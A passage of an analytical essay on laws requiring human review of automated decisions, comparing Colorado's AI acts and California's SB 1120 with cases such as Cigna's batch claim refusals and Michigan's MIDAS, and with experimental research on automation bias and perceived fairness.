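| When does the human act? | While the system is in use | Before the decision if she opts out, or afterwards if she appeals | While the system is in use, and afterwards on appeal |
| What must the human be able to do? | Interpret the output and intervene | Replace the machine, or reconsider its result | Intervene, and reconsider on appeal |
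| Can the person waive it? | No | She can choose not to ask | She can choose not to appeal |
| Would a more accurate machine end it? | Perhaps, by waiver, if human oversight increased the risk | The opt-out, perhaps, if the human were less fair | Perhaps, by waiver, if human oversight increased the risk |
| What remedy follows a breach? | The agency must comply or stop using the AI | The same | The same |
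| Closer to | Safety | Dignity | Safety, with an appeal |

Both OMB memoranda are instructions to agencies, and each states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A member of the public therefore cannot sue an agency simply for ignoring one of them. When OMB consulted the public on a draft of M-24-10 in late 2023, some people asked it to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance.

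A person affected by an agency's decision may still have a statutory right to appeal, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process may entitle her to notice and a hearing. OMB stressed that its safeguards supplemented such laws. But the laws do not generally include a right to choose a human over a machine. M-24-10 offered that choice for some decisions, but it gave nobody a right to enforce it, so OMB could withdraw the choice with another memorandum.

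## Colorado's appeal to a human and California's clinician rule

A statute is harder to withdraw than a memorandum because only a legislature can repeal it. In 2024, Colorado and California each passed a statute requiring human involvement in decisions about individuals. Colorado's statute offered people an appeal to a human if AI had contributed to a decision to deny them a job, loan or home. California's requires a clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Neither statute makes clear why a human must be involved.

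### An appeal "if technically feasible"

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, serious decisions about someone's education, work, finances, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A company that used such a system had to tell people it was using one before it made a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the company had to explain the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal.

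The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". This condition is strange, because a person can nearly always read a file. Even if the software is too opaque to check, a reviewer can look at the applicant's bank statements and form her own view. But the wording shows that the drafters thought the appeal itself was essential, since the company still owed one where human review wasn't feasible. A second program could presumably have decided it. That might satisfy someone who wants an error corrected, but not someone who thinks she is owed a human hearing.

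There was also an exception. The company did not have to offer an appeal if this was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might put her life or safety at risk. Suppose a hospital's software sends a stroke patient to a specialist unit across town, and she would rather stay where she is. If the ambulance has to wait while someone reconsiders, she could suffer brain damage. Under the exception her right to an appeal yields to her own safety. (A separate clause let companies take immediate steps to protect anyone's life or physical safety.)

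The exception makes sense in an emergency, but it was too broad. Delay was only one example of a reason to withhold the appeal, and the exception let the company judge, at least initially, what was in the person's interest. On the dignitary view, the right to be heard belongs to the person, so a company should not be able to give it up for her. An appeal also need not cause delay. An ambulance could leave at once, and a doctor could hear the patient's objection after the patient arrived.

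Most of the act dealt with discrimination. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent it, assess each system's impact every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they found that a system had discriminated. These are safety duties in the broad sense. Consumer Reports (2025), which supported the act, listed human review next to the duty to analyse systems for bias. The appeal was probably meant mainly to catch mistakes that these checks missed, although the act let anyone with an adverse decision appeal, whether or not they could point to a mistake.

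### A law that nobody enforced

The act was due to take effect in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026 after technology companies complained about its cost and its effect on innovation, StateScoop reports. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act, arguing that it violated several parts of the US Constitution, according to HR Dive (2026). The US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking the court for a pause. A magistrate judge then barred enforcement until the court ruled on a motion that xAI had not yet filed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

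The legislature replaced the whole act, so the court never had to decide whether the appeal to a human was lawful. Governor Jared Polis signed the new act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The repeal takes effect on the same day, so the old act is still formally law in early December 2026. But only the attorney general can enforce it, and he confirmed that he would not do so over the summer while the new law was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A Coloradan denied a loan by software this month therefore has a legal right to an appeal but no practical way to enforce it.

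### What became of human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) rewrites the act but keeps the requirements for human review, an explanation and the correction of wrong data. It drops the duty of care against discrimination and the yearly impact assessments, leaving discrimination to the state's existing laws. The legislature thus removed most of the duties that concerned the system as a whole and kept those that an individual can invoke.

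The new act also defines "meaningful human review", which the old one did not. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to conduct a review. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not simply default to the software's output. She must also have enough information to understand the software's limits and the main factors behind its output.

This right applies whenever software "materially influenced" an adverse decision, whether or not the decision was automated. Ranking or scoring the applicant counts if it affected the outcome. If a loan officer in Denver refuses an applicant after looking at her credit score, the applicant can ask for a review without having to prove that the officer merely followed the score, as she might have to in Europe.

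The definition does not require the reviewer to speak to her. However, under the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026), a company that refuses applicants because their information was incomplete would not have to accept more from them until they ask for human review. The review is then their chance to add to the record, which makes it more like a hearing. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft would also require the reviewer to be independent where feasible and able to assess the case without the automated tool.

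The biggest weakness is that companies owe a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which replaces a condition based on what was possible with one based on cost. If a review costs a lender $40, that is trivial next to a mortgage but could exceed the lender's whole profit on a $300 loan. Someone who urgently needs $300 might therefore have a weaker claim to human review than someone buying a second home.

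The draft rules would partly fix this. They would presume that a review is due when a company denies someone a basic need and the harm is severe and irreversible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Under the old act, a person could lose her appeal because she was in danger, whereas the draft rules would give her a stronger claim to one if her loss was serious. Both approaches can be right, since a family facing eviction needs a review before it loses its home, while a stroke patient needs treatment before any review.

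American courts have weighed the cost of hearings since *Mathews v. Eldridge*, so Colorado's cost test is not unusual, though defenders of the dignitary rationale may still object to any such test. Letting the company make the first estimate of what it can afford is more unusual.

Many people will have no right to a review. The act exempts most hospitals and health insurers, except when they make decisions about employment, and treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate state law. It also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. A woman whose benefits stop because software detected that she shares a bank account with her sister might therefore have no right to a review under the act. The privacy group EPIC criticises these exemptions in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* and objects that individuals cannot sue.

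Enforcement will probably be light. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation he thinks can be corrected, though not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need four-tenths of an extra employee. The department has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the state. A refused applicant worries instead that the state will keep its promise and nobody will pursue a company that ignored her request.

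### Who may refuse care in California

California's SB 1120, which has applied since 1 January 2025, mainly concerns the health insurers that Colorado exempts. It governs utilisation review, in which an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary and so whether to pay for it. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may refuse care as not medically necessary. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

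Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers can still use it to help with reviews, but the software must consider the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on group data. It also may not discriminate or replace the clinician's decision, and insurers must periodically review its performance to improve accuracy. The ban does not mention approvals, so insurers can probably still automate those. Requiring a human only for refusals might fit a right based on dignity, but it also suits anyone who thinks that wrongly refusing treatment is worse than wrongly paying for it.

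The legislative analyses of the bill emphasize accuracy. They summarize the arguments of its author, Senator Josh Becker, and its sponsor, the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. Both worried mainly that software could be inaccurate or biased and could miss what was unusual about a patient, so that people would go without care they needed. The duties to test the software and to use the patient's own records follow from this safety rationale.

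Accuracy does not fully explain the rule, though. If it were the only aim, SB 1120 should let an insurer use software that it could prove made fewer mistakes than its doctors, but the bill has no such exception. The legislature may have thought such software was a long way off, but Becker called his bill the Physicians Make Decisions Act, and the sponsor had an obvious interest in keeping medical judgment with its members. A doctor who refuses care without good reason can also lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful that software lacks and gives the patient somebody to blame.

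California's older law is the best evidence against reading the clinician rule as a matter of respect. Long before insurers used AI, the state barred anyone except a competent clinician from refusing care as medically unnecessary. A claims clerk could not do it, however attentive to the patient, yet a clerk would qualify if the purpose were to give patients a decision by a fellow human being. California wanted the decision made by someone who understood medicine and answered to a licensing board.

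Respect for the patient may still play a part. The ban on relying solely on group data resembles Bygrave's worry about the "data shadow", and a patient might resent being treated as an average even if the average fits her. But SB 1120 does not let her speak to the clinician, and the clinician's duty to consider her circumstances improves care whether or not she knows about it. The rule seems to rest mainly on accuracy, then on professional responsibility, and much less on respect.

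### Signing refusals in batches

A doctor can sign a refusal without reviewing the patient's case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the tests and procedures on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for refusal. According to former employees, the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

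At that rate, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in one month. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 5,000 hours, a month's full-time work for about 31 doctors.

This was formally a prior human decision, and the doctors presumably could have said no, unlike the clerk who cannot make exceptions. But a doctor who never opens the file cannot discover that the diagnosis code was wrong or that the patient had an unusual reason for the test, so she adds nothing to safety. She also does nothing for dignity, because she has not listened to the patient or learned who the patient is. The signature may even do harm if patients give up because they believe a doctor considered their case. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

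Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes and did not use AI. It also said that the tool applied to a limited set of common, low-cost tests and was meant to pay doctors faster, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment.

The last point matters, since a refused bill is less dangerous than a refused operation. But it still harms a patient who has to pay, and someone who has received one such bill may skip the next test. The point about AI matters less, because a doctor who reads nothing contributes nothing to the decision, however simple the software is. Cigna's account also leaves its doctors' role unclear. If matching codes takes medical judgment, 1.2 seconds was not enough, and if it doesn't, the only reason to involve a doctor was to satisfy a rule that required one.

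Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, including those based on health plans that promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge was ruling on whether the patients had a valid legal argument and did not determine what Cigna's doctors had done.

SB 1120 would make the same practice harder to defend. It covers any software tool, so an insurer gains nothing by denying that the tool is AI, and it covers reviews after treatment as well as before. A doctor who has not opened a file would struggle to claim to have considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many refusals one doctor may sign in a day, so a regulator would have to ask for the time stamps to see how quickly files were reviewed. The law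 also generally does not cover employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law governs.

### Has the pattern spread?

Clinician rules have spread faster than general appeals. In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws that restrict insurers' use of software to refuse care. Arizona's law addresses the Cigna problem most directly because it requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgment.

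The closest parallel to Colorado's appeal is in California's privacy regulations, which are separate from SB 1120. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027, businesses that replace human judgment with software in significant decisions must generally let people opt out or offer them an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. Colorado gives people no opt-out (DLA Piper, 2026). California's regulations do not apply if a human with the necessary knowledge and authority really took part in the first decision, whereas Colorado's review is available even then.

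### The seven questions

| Question | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado from January 2027 | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A serious adverse decision in which AI was a substantial factor | An adverse decision that software materially influenced | An insurer's decision that care is not medically necessary |
| Who can enforce it? | The attorney general | The attorney general | State regulators |
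| When does the human act? | Afterwards, on appeal | Afterwards, on request | Before the refusal |
| What must the human be able to do? | Review the decision, with no stated standard | Weigh the evidence and change the decision | Judge the patient's clinical needs |
| Can the person waive it? | She can choose not to appeal, and the company can withhold the appeal for her own good | She can choose not to ask | No |
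| Would a more accurate machine end it? | No | No, but the cost of review might | No |
| What remedy follows a breach? | Penalties or court orders | Usually time to put it right, then penalties or court orders | Orders and penalties from regulators |
| Closer to | Safety, in the form of an individual right | Both | Safety, through professional responsibility |

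## What experiments show about catching errors and about feeling respected

California's clinician rule assumes that a doctor will notice when an insurer is about to wrongly refuse care. Colorado's right to a review assumes that people gain something from a human's attention. Both assumptions are partly claims about how people behave, which researchers can test.

### When review makes decisions worse

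A reviewer can correct a machine's mistake, but she can also override an output that was right. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she catches and fixes, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The first term counts the errors she missed, and the second counts the ones she introduced.

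Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the software's errors and wrongly overrides 4 per cent of its correct outputs. If the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time, she misses errors in 8 per cent of decisions and introduces errors in another 3.2 per cent, so her review cuts the error rate from 20 to 11.2 per cent. If the software is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, she misses errors in 2 per cent of decisions and introduces errors in another 3.8 per cent, so her review raises the error rate from 5 to 5.8 per cent. She is equally careful in both cases, but in the second there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override.

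Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*),

which in this example means an error rate above 6.25 per cent. If the software were wrong 1 per cent of the time, a reviewer who caught 60 per cent of its errors would have to spoil fewer than about 0.6 per cent of its correct answers to be of any use.

Telling her to be more suspicious may not help. If a warning leads her to catch 80 per cent of errors but also to override 15 per cent of correct outputs, the break-even point rises to almost 16 per cent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a problem of signal detection, in which an overseer looks for signs of trouble and steps in once the evidence seems strong enough. If she only lowers her threshold, she will catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs. She needs better evidence, or more skill at reading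 it, to catch more errors without spoiling more correct outputs.

The formula counts every error equally, which is a poor way to think about disasters. If *H* is the cost of an error that nobody catches and *K* is the cost of a needless override, review is worthwhile (ignoring the reviewer's wages) if

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K*.

If software at a chemical plant is wrong once in every thousand decisions, an operator with the original 60 and 4 per cent rates would prevent 600 errors and make 39,960 needless interventions over a million decisions. She would make far more mistakes than she prevented. But if a needless intervention costs $1,000 and an uncaught error costs $10 million, she would prevent $6 billion of harm for about $40 million. At these rates, she is worth having whenever an uncaught error costs at least 67 times as much as a needless intervention.

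There can still be a case for keeping an engineer in the control room when the software is very accurate, provided that her interventions are not themselves dangerous and that she catches disastrous errors as often as trivial ones. The second condition is doubtful, because she has had the least practice with the rarest events.

Her success rate may also fall as the machine improves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people who leave more of their work to software have less first-hand command of that work, and so become worse at noticing the software's mistakes. To show how fast AI has improved, it cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65 per cent. An early version of GPT-4 scored 39 per cent in 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 per cent.

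If an expert who would get 65 per cent right replaced the machine's answer with her own whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 94 to 65 per cent. She can help only if she can tell when to trust her own answer over the machine's. These scores don't show that anyone has lost a skill.

### What went wrong in Michigan

The 93 per cent figure that people usually quote about Michigan's fraud-detection system, MIDAS, came from a partial review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of those reviewed.

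The computer did slightly better in the final figures. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the agency had penalised someone who did not appeal. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of them. An investigator had been involved in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those.

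These figures can't show whether investigators halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. The figures also cover only people whom the agency penalised, so they leave out any accusations that investigators dropped. If the two groups of cases had started out alike, and investigators had dropped no genuine fraud, they would have had to drop about 86 per cent of the false accusations to bring the share down from 85 to 44 per cent. Even if they did that well, nearly half of the people they penalised were still not guilty of fraud, because so many of the system's accusations were false to begin with.

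The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the rates. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversals, all from cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in February would appear to have earned about $460 a week while claiming. An investigator who averaged wages the same way would make the same mistake, however carefully she read the file. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

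In another 15 per cent of the reversals, about 1,000 cases, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. Listening to people corrected errors in these cases, whatever its effect on their dignity. A spokesman told Michigan Public, for *State review* (2016), that the agency had changed its practice and that staff now contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

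In most of the reversals in the final review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The computer's findings were often correct about the overpayment but wrong about the person's intention, which is hard to determine from a wage record.

### People who see the machine's advice

Experiments can isolate the effect of seeing a machine's output, which Michigan's figures cannot, because researchers decide at random who sees it. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. Each person judged 25 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some participants also saw a risk-assessment tool's prediction.

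Participants who saw the tool's predictions were less accurate than the tool, and more confident participants tended to do worse. The human check also introduced bias, because participants treated black and white defendants differently although the tool did not use race. When the tool's estimate was higher than people's unaided estimate, its upward influence on their predictions was 25.9 per cent stronger for black defendants than for white defendants. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to give a higher estimate than the tool's when the defendant was black.

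A second study, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 people assess defendants and 732 assess loans. Almost every way of presenting a prediction tool's advice made people more accurate than they were without it. They did best when they made a prediction, saw the tool's, and could then revise their own. But in the study of defendants the tool still did better than the people, scoring 0.803 on average against their 0.768, where 1 is perfect. However the advice was presented, people did not rely on the tool more when it was more accurate. They seem to have improved by moving towards its answers in general rather than by spotting its mistakes.

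*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. These results seriously weaken the safety argument for routine human review of individual decisions. They do less to weaken the argument for having a person ready to stop a rare disaster, because most such experiments measure average performance over ordinary cases.

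Green and Chen's participants were not judges, who may behave differently. Since 2011, Kentucky has required courts to consult a risk assessment before deciding on pretrial release. Green and Chen's review of earlier work reports that the tool recommended release without a money payment for 90 per cent of defendants, but the actual rate of such releases rose only to 35 per cent and then fell back. Kentucky's judges evidently often did not follow the tool, although a judge who disagrees with a risk score may be weighing something other than risk.

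Automation bias lowers *c*, because the overseer accepts outputs she should reject. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can raise *f*.

Recent measurements of automation bias vary a good deal between groups of participants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent, and the cadets at 3.9 per cent. Training may explain some of the gap, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The study counts only mistakes that people made by following bad advice. It does not cover faults that operators miss because no alarm went off, which are probably the greater danger in a control room.

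Expertise does not guarantee that people will catch AI errors either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue images and estimated the percentage of tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their mind about whether the figure was above or below 25 per cent, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make switches from right to wrong more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

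The balance of 29 to 38 depends on how often the AI was wrong, since people who get more bad advice have more chances to take it. The study does not show that pathologists should turn the software off. One remedy is to have people form a view before they see the machine's output, which was the most accurate arrangement Green and Chen tested. The pathologists in this study had already formed a view, and they still gave up a correct one 38 times.

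The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable opinion of AI. An employer that lets staff accept an output with one click but makes them write a paragraph to justify every override is likely to get fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken. That may suit the employer if the software is good, but if it is bad, more of its errors are likely to go uncorrected.

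### Will a human stop discriminatory software?

EU law relies on people to stop software from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people do this. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the part of job and loan applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received some experimental money, which tripled, and chose how much of it to pay back.

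The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both. Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

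Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair version of the AI, they were no longer biased against men, but the study found no such improvement for nationality. With the generic version, they discriminated against women instead of men, and against Italians. They were just as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one.

The researchers had warned people using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but people still trusted the biased software no less than the fair one. The warning may have done some good, since no group used the generic version without it for comparison. Still, the result raises doubts about how much it helps to make overseers aware of their own tendencies, as Article 14(4) aims to do for automation bias.

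A more charitable explanation is that participants followed the generic version because the experiment paid them for picking strong performers, and that version was more accurate in the researchers' own checks, at about 91 per cent against 85 per cent. Real employers often create the same incentive. The 13 participants who discussed their decision-making in interviews afterwards tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

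Even when the software gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. People can evidently still absorb the software's bias when they ignore its grades nearly half the time.

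The EU Policy Lab's own summary of the study (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported. The second is less clear, because people who often disregarded the generic version probably passed on less of its bias than they would have by obeying it. But tossing a coin for some of the decisions would have diluted the bias in a similar way, whereas correcting discrimination requires overseers to disagree with the software in the right cases.

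The professionals in the experiment would have struggled to detect a preference for men, because each saw only 12 pairs and the choices also differed in age, income and education. Someone with the results of all the choices could have found it in an afternoon.

### What an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues sort the conditions for good oversight into five questions, three about monitoring and two about intervening. The framework grew out of a research seminar in 2025, and they did not test whether meeting the conditions produces any particular success rate. The framework is still useful for understanding why so many reviewers have failed.

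| Condition | Question | A case where it was missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Does she have the right information? | Michigan's staff often had quarterly wages and no weekly breakdown |
| Detection | Can she notice the warning signs? | Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal |
| Interpretation | Does she read the signs correctly? | Green and Chen's participants could not judge how accurate the tool was |
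| Capability | Does she have the authority, skill and willingness to act? | Some of Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals put their company's interests before fairness |
| Feasibility | Can she act in time and at a reasonable cost? | People checking an AI's labels corrected less when it took more effort |

Laws tend to focus on an overseer's capability, because training and authority are easy to require. But a Michigan investigator with full authority and excellent training would still have lacked the weekly wage records. The agency found that employers were often slow to comply with requests for them.

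Gaube and colleagues distinguish three tasks for an overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Taking over is the least demanding, although the overseer must understand the situation when the system fails. The pooled experiments suggest that people seldom manage the third. A law that requires "effective" oversight without specifying which task it means could set a standard that most workplaces meet or one that almost none do.

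Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight into several layers. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist might correct the report on one patient while a safety officer looks for patterns across thousands of scans. If the errors cluster in one group of patients, the hospital can stop using the software for that group, and a compliance officer could require the developer to retrain it. The researchers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment found the software's preference for men much as the safety officer would, by looking at many decisions together.

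Adding people can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they saw a risk that each would leave the job to the other. The EU's rule that two people must confirm a face match could have the same problem. The expected benefit of a second check depends on the first checker looking just as hard when she knows that someone else will look too.

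### Does the preference for humans survive a hearing?

Experiments on dignity usually ask people how fair or legitimate a decision seems. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments comparing how fair people thought legal proceedings were before a human judge and before an AI judge. People considered the human judge fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions people could interpret, and in some circumstances people thought proceedings before an AI judge were at least as fair as those before a human one.

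They call this "algorithmic offsetting", which is a good name because a hearing can offset a preference for humans without removing it. Suppose people rate fairness out of seven, giving a human judge 4.5 and a machine 3.5, and a hearing adds one point to either rating. A machine with a hearing then ties with a human who doesn't hold one. But a human who does hold one gets 5.5, so the preference for humans is as strong as before. It shrinks only if a hearing adds more to the machine's rating than to the human's.

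Both comparisons matter to a legislature. If it can afford to give everyone a human hearing, it should compare that with a machine hearing. If the realistic alternative is a clerk who reads the file and never meets the applicant, it should compare the clerk's review with a machine hearing.

In the experiments, people's preference for the human judge seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case than on doubts about whether the party had a chance to speak or whether the judge understood her. If so, many people who say a human judge is fairer are relying on the safety rationale, because they think the human will do a better job. Their preference should then weaken as they learn how accurate the machine is, unlike that of people who object to machine judgment as such.

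*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster but trusted a human more. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complex. This fits the view that some decisions call for empathy, but people may also simply expect a machine to misunderstand a custody dispute and decide it wrongly.

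Martin and Waldman (2023) tested other safeguards in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* by giving people short descriptions of companies' automated decisions and varying the details. Notices and impact statements did not generally make the decisions seem more legitimate. Offering an appeal did when the outcome was bad, but neither an appeal nor a good outcome made up for basing a decision on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or race.

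People therefore seem to want a way to object more than they want paperwork. This is weak support for Colorado's new act, which keeps the review and drops the yearly impact assessments. It is weak because impact assessments are meant to find discrimination, and they can do that even if they don't impress anyone.

People's sense of fairness also depends heavily on whether a decision favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) asked workers on an online platform to judge an algorithm that awarded a qualification they might want. They rated it fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than being told that it made far more errors for some groups than for others. The study tested only one level of group bias, so a more extreme level might have changed the result. Even so, a company could raise its fairness ratings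 by approving more people while treating a minority badly.

### Feeling respected and being respected

Ratings like these are good evidence about some questions. The robot-court experiments count against the claim that only a human can make people feel heard. And a court that worries people will stop obeying decisions they consider unfair needs to know what people consider unfair.

Ratings of how respected people feel are much weaker evidence about whether a decision actually respects them. A widow may give a higher rating to a fraudster who listens patiently to her troubles than to an official who spends a whole day looking for a way to help her and then sends a curt letter. Ratings also can't settle the strong dignity claim that respect requires another person's judgment, because that claim implies that an applicant judged by a machine is wronged even if she is content, and a dissatisfied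 applicant wouldn't prove it true.

Most of the participants were also imagining a case or reading about someone else's. A person who is about to lose her home may care less about the judge's manner than a volunteer does, or much more. Researchers could learn more by following real applicants and recording both what happened and how the applicants felt about it. They could check whether the applicant said anything new, whether the decision-maker considered it, and whether it could have changed the result. Michigan's agency did a rough version of this when it counted the reversals that resulted from contacting a claimant.

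These questions matter because a human's presence can change how people feel without changing anything else. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks whether oversight adds anything meaningful or merely persuades people to trust AI, and describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment. One leaves the plans entirely to the software. If the other employed a doctor who signed every plan unread, as Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals, the error rate would be the same as without her. Her patients might well report feeling better cared for, at least until they learned that she hadn't read their plans.
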